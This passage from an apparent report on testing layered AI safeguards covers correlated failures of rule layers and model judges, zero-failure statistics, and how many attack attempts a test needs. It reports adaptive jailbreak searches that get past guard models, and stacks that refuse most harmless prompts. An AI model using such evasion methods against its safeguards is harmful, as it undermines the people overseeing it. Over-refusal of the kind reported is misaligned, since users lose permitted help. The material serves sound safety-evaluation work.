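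Adding the other six layers to the guard model increased refusals of harmless prompts far more than it reduced successful attacks. The share of attacks that got through fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, while the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 26% to 83%. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen to test for excessive refusal, the guard model alone refused 35% and the full stack refused 99.5%.

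*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even more extreme case in agents. It tested 13 defences against indirect prompt injection, alone and in combinations of up to four, on tasks such as banking and sending messages. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 13.3% of runs and the agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks. One four-layer stack stopped all 240 attacked runs, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks (5%). With a simpler stack of two defences, attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs and the agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks.

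Chen and colleagues traced the causes of the four-layer stack's 38 failures on ordinary tasks. Interactions between layers caused 30 of them, and a single layer caused the same failure by itself in only six. For example, one defence marked text from outside sources by adding eight characters. It also marked the file number "3", so when the agent tried to open the file, the tool reported that no such file existed. In another task, a layer that rewrote text changed "Congrats" to "Congratulations", although the user had asked for an exact message.

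These failures also affect the security result. In the attacked runs, the four-layer stack never let the agent take any action that changed something outside it, such as sending a message or editing a file, so the agent couldn't have carried out an attack. When Chen and colleagues changed the stack to record where cleaned text had come from, the agent completed 35% of ordinary tasks, and still no attack succeeded. The original stack had lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 75 percentage points, and at least 30 of those points were unnecessary for security against those attacks. Testers can't detect this loss from a low bypass rate alone, so they also have to measure ordinary tasks on the same assembled stack.

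A programming error can look like protection. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes four stacked defences for an agent's memory. In an early version, wrapping the defences around one another cut one of them off from the memory store, and it failed on every question. The experimenters noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the error before the reported runs. They warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

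### Fixed rules and model judges

The layers in Yang's experiment inspect proposed actions without changing them, so this kind of interference cannot occur, and the experiment is a cleaner test of whether failure rates multiply. It used a rule layer with 174 text patterns and four language models as judges, three from one vendor and one from another. Every layer gave a verdict on the same 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which were harmful enough that the correct response was to block them. This is a same-prompt comparison, in the terms of the previous experiment, so the joint result can be read directly from the verdicts.

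In the two pairs described earlier, multiplying the miss rates was about right for the rules and one judge, but gave only about a fifth of the true joint rate for two judges. The gap grows quickly with more judges. If referrals to a human count as misses, the four judges each missed between 9.8% and 19.1% of harmful actions. Multiplying their rates predicts that all four would miss 0.16 of the 560 harmful actions, but all four missed 19. The rule layer caught 17 of those 19.

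Yang expresses such results as a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would give the joint miss rate that the real stack has. If P is the share of actions that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, then

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln P ÷ ln g

Two judges that each miss 10.5% and together miss 5.2% give ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Adding the second judge was therefore worth about a third of an independent layer. The rules and one of these judges give 2.06, and a figure slightly above 2 means that they missed the same actions a little less often than chance would give. The full results are:

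| Stack | Referrals count as catches | Referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.21–1.57 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Three judges from one vendor | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

The last row is based on only two actions that every layer missed, so its figures are very rough. The measure is also harder to interpret when the layers differ in quality. Suppose one layer misses 50% of actions, another misses 5%, and the first misses everything the second misses. The weaker layer then adds nothing, but the formula gives 1.6, its minimum for those miss rates, instead of 1. In most of Yang's pooled results the minimum is close to 1, so the difference between rules and judges is real in those cases.

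Using judges from different vendors helped little. A fifth judge, from a third vendor, was tested on two of the three sets of cases. When referrals counted as misses, pairs made up of this judge and one of the others were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers. Using a different kind of safeguard helped much more, perhaps because a text pattern and a language model tend to miss different actions.

The close match between rules and judges is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how the cases were mixed. The 560 harmful actions came from three sets. The rules missed about 6% of actions in the first two and 53% in the third, which covers areas such as cloud systems that the rules were not written for. The judges' miss rates did not jump in the same way. Combining sets that are hard for different layers can hide a tendency for those layers to fail together within each set. After adjusting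 for the mix of sets, the odds that one judge missed an action were about twice as high if the rules had also missed it. There were so few joint misses that this could be chance, but Yang could not establish independence for any of the rule-and-judge pairs.

The choice of cases also favoured the rules in other ways. The project that built the rule layer supplied all three sets, tuned the rules on one of them, and added rules to close a gap that another had exposed. On 558 risky code snippets from an outside team, the rules missed 431, and the overlap between their misses and those of each of three judges was about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The judges' misses still overlapped much more with one another than with those of the rules. Mixing different kinds of layer therefore kept its advantage on the new cases, but multiplying the per-layer results no longer gave a near-perfect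 estimate of the combined result.

### What one more layer adds

If failures overlap, the most accurate layer is not always the most useful one to add. Yang tested this by taking each possible group of three judges and counting how many of the actions that all three had missed would be caught by a new layer. The counts below add up the results for all four groups, with referrals counted as misses, so the same action can appear more than once:

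| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the average fourth judge had nearly the same miss rate, but the rules caught almost four times as many of the remaining actions. The extra cloud rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the stack let through exactly the same actions as before because at least one judge in every group already stopped the actions those rules caught.

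A product estimate has the same flaw. Lowering one layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% lowers the product by 20% whatever the other layers do, but in these stacks it did not lower the overall miss rate at all. This result covers only one set of extra rules, and other improvements may well catch actions that the judges miss. A developer can find out only by testing which attempts still get past the rest of the stack.

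The list of 50 patterns missed most harmful actions but caught a few that three judges had missed. It still wasn't a good layer, since the full rule set caught far more. A good layer has to catch harmful actions reliably and miss different ones from the other layers. On the cloud cases, even a completely independent rule layer would have let through about half of the harmful actions that the other layer missed.

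How a tester counts referrals can change which layer looks best. One of the four judges referred 47 harmful actions to a human, far more than any other layer. The other three judges all missed 26 of the 560 actions when referrals counted as catches. Adding the fourth judge appeared to catch 21 of those 26, but eight of these catches were referrals and only 13 were blocks. All four judges together missed 19 actions (3.4%) when only blocks counted as catches, and five (0.9%) when referrals counted too.

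Yang found five conclusions that changed in this way, and the looser count always favored the judge that referred the most actions. Under that count, for example, this judge looked the most accurate and the least correlated with the others, but under the stricter count it was ordinary on both measures. Neither count is always right. A referral is a catch if a reviewer examines every referral before the action runs and reliably stops the harmful ones, but without such a reviewer the layer has stopped nothing. The experiment included no human reviewers, so it cannot show what share of referred actions they would have stopped.

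The biggest gap in Yang's evidence is that nobody adapted the harmful actions to the safeguards. People and language models wrote them as test cases. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of the patterns, then look for a version that also gets past the judge. The two layers may therefore share many weaknesses that an attacker could find, even if they rarely fail together on ordinary test cases.

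A fixed set of attacks succeeded between 0% and 0.4% of the time against three of Chen and colleagues' stacks. Designing attacks for each complete stack raised the success rates to between 8% and 11%, based on 100 runs each. The two-layer stack and the four-layer stack that had broken most ordinary tasks both let through 8% of these attacks.

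## What a test with no bypasses proves, and how many attempts it takes

Chen and colleagues' four-layer stack stopped the fixed set of attacks in all 240 runs, but a stack that lets through 1 attack in 100 would stop 240 in a row about 9% of the time. A test with no bypasses sets an upper limit on the bypass rate but can't show that the rate is zero. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to attacks designed to beat this particular stack.

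### Deriving the bound

Suppose that a stack's true bypass rate is p and that a tester draws n attempts independently from the attack distribution. The stack stops each attempt with probability 1 − p, so it stops all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% zero-failure bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 240 attempts the bound is 1.24%. To find how many clean attempts a given target requires, solve for n instead:

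n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The tester therefore needs about 3/p attempts, and n clean attempts give an upper bound of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it for doctors in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They recommend it for series of more than 30 patients. With 10 patients, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%, but with 240 the two results are almost equal.

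The exact formula is a special case of the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which is calculated from the binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of bypasses in n independent attempts. The usual margin of error, based on a bell curve, is useless here because it shrinks to zero when no bypasses are observed. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) recommends exact binomial calculations for medical studies with few or no adverse events.

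Statistical software usually reports a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows only 2.5% error at the upper end and gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n after n attempts with no bypasses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives both the one-sided and two-sided formulas. For 520 attempts with no bypasses, the one-sided limit is 0.57% and the two-sided limit is 0.71%. The one-sided limit is the natural choice because a safety claim concerns only whether the bypass rate is too high, but developers need to state which one they used.

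The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every bypass. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists perfect failure detection among the conditions for using it. If an automated grader recognises only 60% of harmful answers, a test of n attempts with no recorded bypasses supports an upper bound on the bypass rate of 5/n instead of 3/n.

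### The number of attempts for each target

These are the smallest numbers of independent attempts, all without a bypass, that support each target rate:

| Target rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

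Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more attempts, while a target bypass rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Related attempts, such as rewordings of one prompt, provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so a test made up of them needs more attempts.

Engineers use the same numbers for other safety systems. Ladkin matches them to the levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. For a function that acts only on demand, the strictest level requires a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 demands without failure at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%.

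### Good stacks that fail the test

A tester can pass a stack that misses its target or fail one that meets it. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call the chances of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. The 95% confidence level limits only the consumer's risk. With the minimum number of attempts, the producer's risk is very high:

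| True bypass rate | Chance of passing with no bypass |
|---|---|
| Equal to the target | 5% |
| Half the target | 22% |
| A fifth of the target | 55% |
| A tenth of the target | 74% |
| 1/28 of the target | 90% |
| 1/100 of the target | 97% |

A stack exactly at the target would let through about three attempts on average during the test. To have a 90% chance of letting through none, a stack must average only 0.105, which is about 28 times lower. A developer with a target of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs a stack with a bypass rate of about 1 in 284,000 to have a 90% chance of passing.

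Allowing a few bypasses makes the test fairer to good stacks, but it takes more attempts. After one bypass in n attempts, the 95% upper limit is about 4.7/n, and after two it is about 6.3/n. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the options are:

| Bypasses allowed | 95% limit | Attempts needed | How far below the target the true rate must be for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | 28 times |
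| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 | 8.9 times |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 | 5.7 times |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 | 3.3 times |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 | 2.4 times |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a tester plans for 30,000 attempts with no bypasses, sees one bypass, and extends the test to 47,000 attempts. If the tester passes the stack when no second bypass appears, a stack exactly at the target has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

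### Repairing the stack after a bypass

A developer who finds a bypass will usually want to fix it. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the same situation at a nuclear reactor. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software meant to shut the reactor down would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. This took 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. One failure in 6,636 demands would have supported the same claim, but the regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so the operator would have had to fix it.

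Repairing a program may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do, and that only a long run without failures can rule out a bad repair. Retraining a classifier may likewise let through attempts that the old one caught, so the count of attempts without a bypass has to start again.

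Starting again with the same number of attempts looks strict because it discards every earlier success. But it also discards the failure, which may be evidence that the system is poor. Littlewood and Wright calculated how long the second test at the reactor should be if the tester kept both kinds of evidence and gave no credit for the repair:

| Demand on which the first test failed | Further clean demands required |
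|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

Repeating the original test is too lenient after an early failure and too strict after a late one. These figures don't account for new faults the repair might introduce.

A worse problem with repeating the test is that any system will eventually pass, even if none of the repairs works. With a target bypass rate of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, a stack exactly at the target needs 20 tests on average to get one with no bypasses. That takes only about 190,000 attempts in total, because each failed test stops at the first bypass. Reporting just the final test leaves out the most important evidence, so developers should also publish the number of failed tests.

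Rerunning earlier attempts on a repaired stack still provides some evidence. Suppose that one of n attempts got past the original stack, that the developer used only that attempt to make the repair, and that the repaired stack stops all n. This supports an upper limit of 4.7/n on the repaired stack's bypass rate, because only one of the n attempts got past either version, and the repaired stack's rate can't be higher than the rate at which attempts get past at least one version. If the repaired stack stopped n new attempts instead, the limit would be lower, at 3/n, so rerunning old attempts makes sense mainly when new ones take a lot of work to write.

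Unlike most repairs, lowering a classifier's threshold so that it blocks more need not restart the count. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) propose setting the threshold after the test so that the classifier catches every case it should, but they warn that this could make the result look too good. The 95% bound still holds if the developer changes only one threshold, and only as far as needed to stop every attempt in the test. The remaining bypass rate can then exceed p only if none of the n attempts came from the fraction p that the classifier scores as least suspicious, which again has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Retraining the classifier has no such guarantee, because the developer can fit it to the test attempts in many ways.

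A lower threshold flags more harmless users. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues illustrate their method with simulated software that estimates shoppers' ages and has to flag everyone under 18. Because of one unusually large error in a test with 600 minors, the software had to flag everyone it estimated to be younger than 26.9, including 29% of adults aged 18 to 50.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the test procedure. If a stack's true bypass rate is above the bound, a test of that size has less than a 5% chance of finding no bypasses. People often misread the 95% as the probability that a stack which passed meets its target. Ladkin, for example, describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question.

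Suppose developers test 100 stacks against a target bypass rate of 1 in 10,000. Ninety have a rate just above the target, and the other ten have a rate of 1 in a million. On average, about 4.5 of the bad stacks and 9.7 of the good ones will pass. Almost a third of the stacks that pass miss the target, even though every test had 95% confidence.

The confidence level also doesn't show how often the stack fails if it misses the target. Littlewood and Wright call it "dangerously misleading" to treat 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 as if the rate were known to be 1 in 1,000. The remaining 1% covers failure rates from slightly above 1 in 1,000 to failure on every demand.

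The bound also isn't an estimate of the bypass rate. If one stack stops all 100 attempts and a newer one stops all 1,000, the bounds are about 3% and 0.3%. They differ only because the newer stack faced more attempts, so the results don't suggest that it is better. A developer who used the first bound as a baseline would report a tenfold improvement that the tests can't show.

Using an upper limit as if it were an estimate can hide a danger. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate looks cautious, but it gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, compared with 5.3% using their best estimate of the rate.

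### Starting beliefs and future attempts

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that a stack meets its target, but it requires a *prior*, which states how plausible each possible bypass rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, n attempts with no bypasses give a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/(n + 1). This is almost the same as the classical bound. But the uniform prior is hard to defend, because it assumes a 50% chance that more than half of all attempts get through.

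Other priors can give very different answers from the same data. Winkler and colleagues revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new dye for X-ray images. The uniform prior gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The Jeffreys prior, also common among people who want to assume little, gives about 1.1%. A prior based on the older dye, which harmed 15 patients in 10,000, gives 0.11%.

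Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should use what they know, which seems right for the dye. Using prior knowledge is harder to justify for a safeguard stack, because attackers change their methods, so an earlier stack's record may be a poor guide to the next one, and because the developer who chooses the prior usually wants the stack to pass. Also publishing the result under a uniform prior would let readers see how much of the claim comes from the test.

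A strong prior can also mean that the test changes the conclusion very little. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have at least an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but that has been tested for only a thousand. In one of their examples, a thousand hours without failure raises an observer's estimate of that chance to the required 50% only if the estimate was already 45.8% before the test.

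For an observer who starts with no useful beliefs, Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple prediction. After a period t₀ without failure, the probability of no failure in a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). There is therefore only an even chance that the system will run without failure for as long again. With a uniform prior, the equivalent result for a safeguard stack that has stopped n attempts is

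probability of stopping the next m = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

For the developer who expects 10,000 serious attempts a year and sets a target bypass rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of a year without a bypass is 75% after 29,956 clean test attempts. Raising that probability to 90% takes about 90,000 clean attempts, and raising it to 99% takes about 990,000. This probability is closer to what the developer wants to know than a bound on the bypass rate, but it also assumes that next year's attacks resemble those in the test.

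### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of test prompts, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. The table gives what Kaur calls the false-certification probability, the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful outputs will produce none during the test:

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
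|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If the true bypass rate is 1 in 100, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the probability of seeing no bypasses below 5%. Seven of the eight suites have that many. None has the 2,995 needed if the rate is 1 in 1,000. Finding no bypasses on the largest suite supports an upper limit of about 1 in 700 on the bypass rate.

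Kaur's audit shows the most that tests of these sizes could prove. Kaur used only the size of each suite, assumed the rates, treated the prompts as independent, and ran no models for this calculation. Two of the suites don't measure attacks: XSTest contains 250 safe prompts for detecting excessive refusal, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions.

Comparing the harm rates of two systems takes more attempts than setting an upper limit on the rate of one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520-prompt suite, the chance is only 22.6%.

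Kaur also compares how much a clean result and a single failure should change a belief. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and both seem equally likely before a test of 520 prompts. A clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%, while one harmful output raises it to 61%, so the failure is stronger evidence. If the lower rate is always half the higher one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%, and above that the clean result is stronger. For a test of n prompts, this crossover is at a rate of roughly 0.69/n.

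Kaur uses this to argue that a clean test can outweigh an observed failure, but there is only a narrow range of failure rates in which the two conflict and the clean test is stronger. Above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, as Kaur notes, because a model with the higher rate would probably have failed more often. At the low rates that matter for catastrophic misuse, the failure is much stronger evidence. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it is about 26 times as strong as the clean result on Kaur's logarithmic scale. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean attempts can rule out.

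Kaur bases the required evidence on how bad an error would be, which the 95% confidence convention ignores. If deploying an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds are even before the test, a clean result has to shift the odds a hundredfold. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 0.5% then takes 915 prompts, and distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 takes 92,097. The second figure is about three times the 29,956 in the usual table, partly because the test has to distinguish the target rate from one only half as high.

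### What the attempts cost

Whether such numbers are affordable depends on who or what makes the attempts. Suppose that an automated attempt costs 10 cents, including the grading, and that a human tester costs $100 an hour and makes ten attempts in that time. At 95% confidence, a clean test then costs:

| Target rate | Automated attempts | Human hours | Human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $30 | 30 | $3,000 |
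| 1 in 1,000 | $300 | 300 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3,000 | 3,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $30,000 | 30,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in a million | $300,000 | 300,000 | $30 million |

At these prices, a large developer could pay for even the last row with automated attempts. Kaur treats 100,000 attempts as the feasible limit and concludes that clean tests can't certify the rarest harms. That many automated attempts would cost $10,000 here, so the limit depends on budget. With human testers, even testing for a bypass rate of 1 in 10,000 takes more than a year and a half of one person's working time.

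But automated attempts are cheap partly because they are simple. An automated search for a working prompt may send the stack a hundred queries before it succeeds or stops. If each query costs 10 cents, a search costs $10, as much as a human attempt. A budget of $30,000 would pay for either 300,000 single prompts or 3,000 searches. If none got through, the developer could claim a bypass rate below 1 in 100,000 for the prompts or below 1 in 1,000 for the searches. The second claim may be more useful, since Chen and colleagues' results show how far the rate can rise when attackers design their attacks for the stack.

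The table also leaves out the cost of failed tests. A stack ten times better than its target still fails the test about a quarter of the time, and after each failure the developer must pay for a repair and another test.

### Flight software and rare demands

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could never show that flight software was safe enough. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Flight-control software receives about ten inputs a second, so each input must have an extremely low chance of causing a failure. If a tester can run inputs no faster than the aircraft does, a system that just meets the requirement will run for an average of 1.14 million years before it fails.

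The result changes completely if the system receives inputs less often in use but the tester can still run each one in a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in use | Average test time before a failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A clean test at 95% confidence would take three times as long in each case. Butler and Finelli thought the lower rows would rarely help in practice, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and checking the output can take longer than producing it.

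The reactor software that Littlewood and Wright describe belongs near the bottom of this table. A reactor rarely needs an emergency shutdown, and the operator had a simulator that could produce thousands of realistic demands. The target of 1 in 1,000 was also modest, because the reactor had other protection, including a simpler backup system.

Against automated attacks, an AI safeguard stack resembles the reactor software. Ten thousand serious attempts a year is one every 53 minutes. If a test attempt takes a minute and the tester runs a hundred at once, 29,956 attempts take about five hours. Checking the results is also easier than you would expect from Butler and Finelli's warning, because a good stack blocks nearly every attempt and the tester has to examine only the answers it lets through.

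Testing against human experts is much closer to testing the flight software. Most of the time goes into devising the attack, and a tester can't do that any faster than a real attacker. If a serious attack takes an expert a week, 29,956 of them would take one person about 600 years. A developer could more realistically run 60 week-long attacks. If all of them failed, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 20 such attacks would succeed.

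## What counts as one trial, and which attacks the result covers

The bound of 1 in 20 from 60 week-long attacks needs no assumption about how the layers fail together. It does assume that the attacks are independent trials, that they resemble real attacks, that the testers score them correctly, and that they run against the same stack users will reach. If any of these assumptions is false, the true bypass rate can be far above the bound.

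### Attempts built from the same template

Testers often produce attempts by rewording a template. If the stack recognises the template, it will probably stop most of the variants, so the 25th variant adds less evidence than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If each template has m variants, and the outcomes of any two variants have correlation r, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

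The design effect is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the number of bypasses. Each variant contributes its own variance plus r times that amount for each of the m − 1 other variants of the same template. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would provide as much information. In an example from Kaur, 25 variants per template with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of attempts.

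Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula, because the design effect describes variance and not the chance of seeing no bypasses. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own bypass rate. For 30,000 clean attempts from 1,200 templates, the choice makes a large difference:

| How the tester treats the variants | 95% upper bound |
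|---|---|
| All 30,000 attempts independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Correlation 0.1, beta-binomial model | 1 in 4,900 |
| Correlation 0.1, effective sample size in the usual formula | 1 in 2,900 |
| Each template counts once | 1 in 400 |

A clean test cannot show which row is right, because r can't be estimated when every attempt has the same outcome. The tester has to measure r on a weaker stack, such as one with some layers switched off, and hope that the value also holds for the full stack. The last row doesn't depend on r, but it does assume that the templates are independent. Writing more templates is usually better than writing more variants. With 10,000 templates and three variants of each, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size from 30,000 to 25,000.

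Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models of similar rank on a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, and one pair of models had a design effect of 31.5.

Related prompts aren't always labeled as related. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped attack prompts automatically by similarity of meaning and estimated a success rate for each group. They found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set of attacks, their method lowered the estimated success rate from 31% to about 26%. Part of such a change comes from weighting every group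 equally regardless of size, which also changes the attack distribution.

### Prompts, responses and campaigns

A tester also has to decide what to count. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four cases in which the model gave a harmful response. The rate per prompt is 4 in 328, or 1.2%. But users receive responses, and the test produced 1,640 of them. If each case was a prompt with at least one harmful response, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the exact rate.

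The choice of what counts as one trial matters more when an attacker learns from each reply. Suppose an expert sends 100 probes and bases each one on the stack's reaction to the last. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. An independent repetition has to start over with a different expert or random seed and no shared information. If 30 such campaigns all fail, the tester has 30 trials and can claim only that fewer than about 1 in 10 campaigns would succeed. Counting the 3,000 probes as separate trials would give a bound of 1 in 1,000.

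A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. In another of Kaur's examples, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign would succeed 85% of the time even against an acceptable model, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Testers can estimate the success rate against an unsafe model by running the same campaign on a model they know to be vulnerable. The rate against an acceptable model is harder to measure because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

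One attempt can also change how the stack responds to later ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a program that works 65,535 times in a row, then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. The paper uses this example to argue that statistical testing makes unwarranted assumptions about software. The example is a good objection to counting consecutive runs as separate trials, but a tester could avoid this by starting each run from a random counter value. A safeguard stack may similarly store earlier messages or flag suspicious accounts. If a tester sends every attempt from one account, the stack may block the later ones only because of the earlier ones. Each trial should therefore start with a new account and conversation, unless real attackers would have to reuse theirs.

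### Attacks that the test left out

Suppose a stack stops 30,000 independent attempts in English, and 1% of real attacks use a language that none of its layers can read. The bound on the bypass rate for English attempts is 1 in 10,000, but the deployed stack could let through 1% of attacks, a hundred times as many. If all real attacks used that language, it could let through every one. Kaur makes the general point that a test with no bypasses on one attack distribution doesn't limit the bypass rate on another without an assumption that links the two.

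One possible linking assumption is that no kind of attack is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test. The bypass rate in deployment is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so 30,000 clean attempts support a bound of 1 in 1,000. A tester can ensure the assumption holds for a list of ten known attack types by making 3,000 attempts of each. If all the attempts are clean, the bound is 1 in 1,000 even if attackers use only the most effective type. The bound needs no correction for testing ten types, because the whole test is clean only if the attempts of every type are, including the most effective one. It doesn't cover attack types that aren't on the list.

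Choosing a realistic mix of attacks is difficult because there is little public data on real ones. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, prompts within the test sets scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Developers have logs of their own users' attempts, but attacks that every layer missed may not be flagged in them.

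Alotaibi and Ahmed showed how much the type of attack can matter. Their first search combined fluent sentences from a fixed pool. The second used a language model that read the target's reply and rewrote its own prompt. The second search evaluated a median of only 24 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour, compared with 720 for the first. These are the successes in 300 attempts against Vicuna, with and without the guard model:

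| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 222 (74%) | 67 (22%) |
| Guard model | 9 (3%) | 58 (19%) |

The second search had a thirtieth of the first's budget and, as that would suggest, was much weaker against Vicuna alone. But the guard model let through six times as many of its attacks, which a smaller budget can't explain. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the guard flags the first search's combined sentences as an attempted jailbreak but classifies the second's rewritten requests as harmless.

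The ranking of the safeguards also depended on the attack. Under the first search alone, the guard looked by far the best of the seven, since the others let through between 65% and 75%. Under the second search, a system prompt that encourages refusal let through 7%, less than the guard did.

Running more attempts does not make up for leaving out the most effective attacks. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the research institute AI4I (2026) attacked Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. A test that used only the fixed templates would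 have measured their low success rate precisely but missed most of the jailbreaks.

### Attackers who adapt

The reactor software described earlier faces demands that do not depend on its weaknesses. But attackers choose which prompts to send to a safeguard stack, and Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that their choices change the bypass rate. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 prompts gets past a stack. Once an attacker finds one, they can reuse it and share it. The success rate may then rise from 0.01% to nearly 100% until the developer blocks that prompt, so no fixed attack distribution describes attempts both before and after the discovery.

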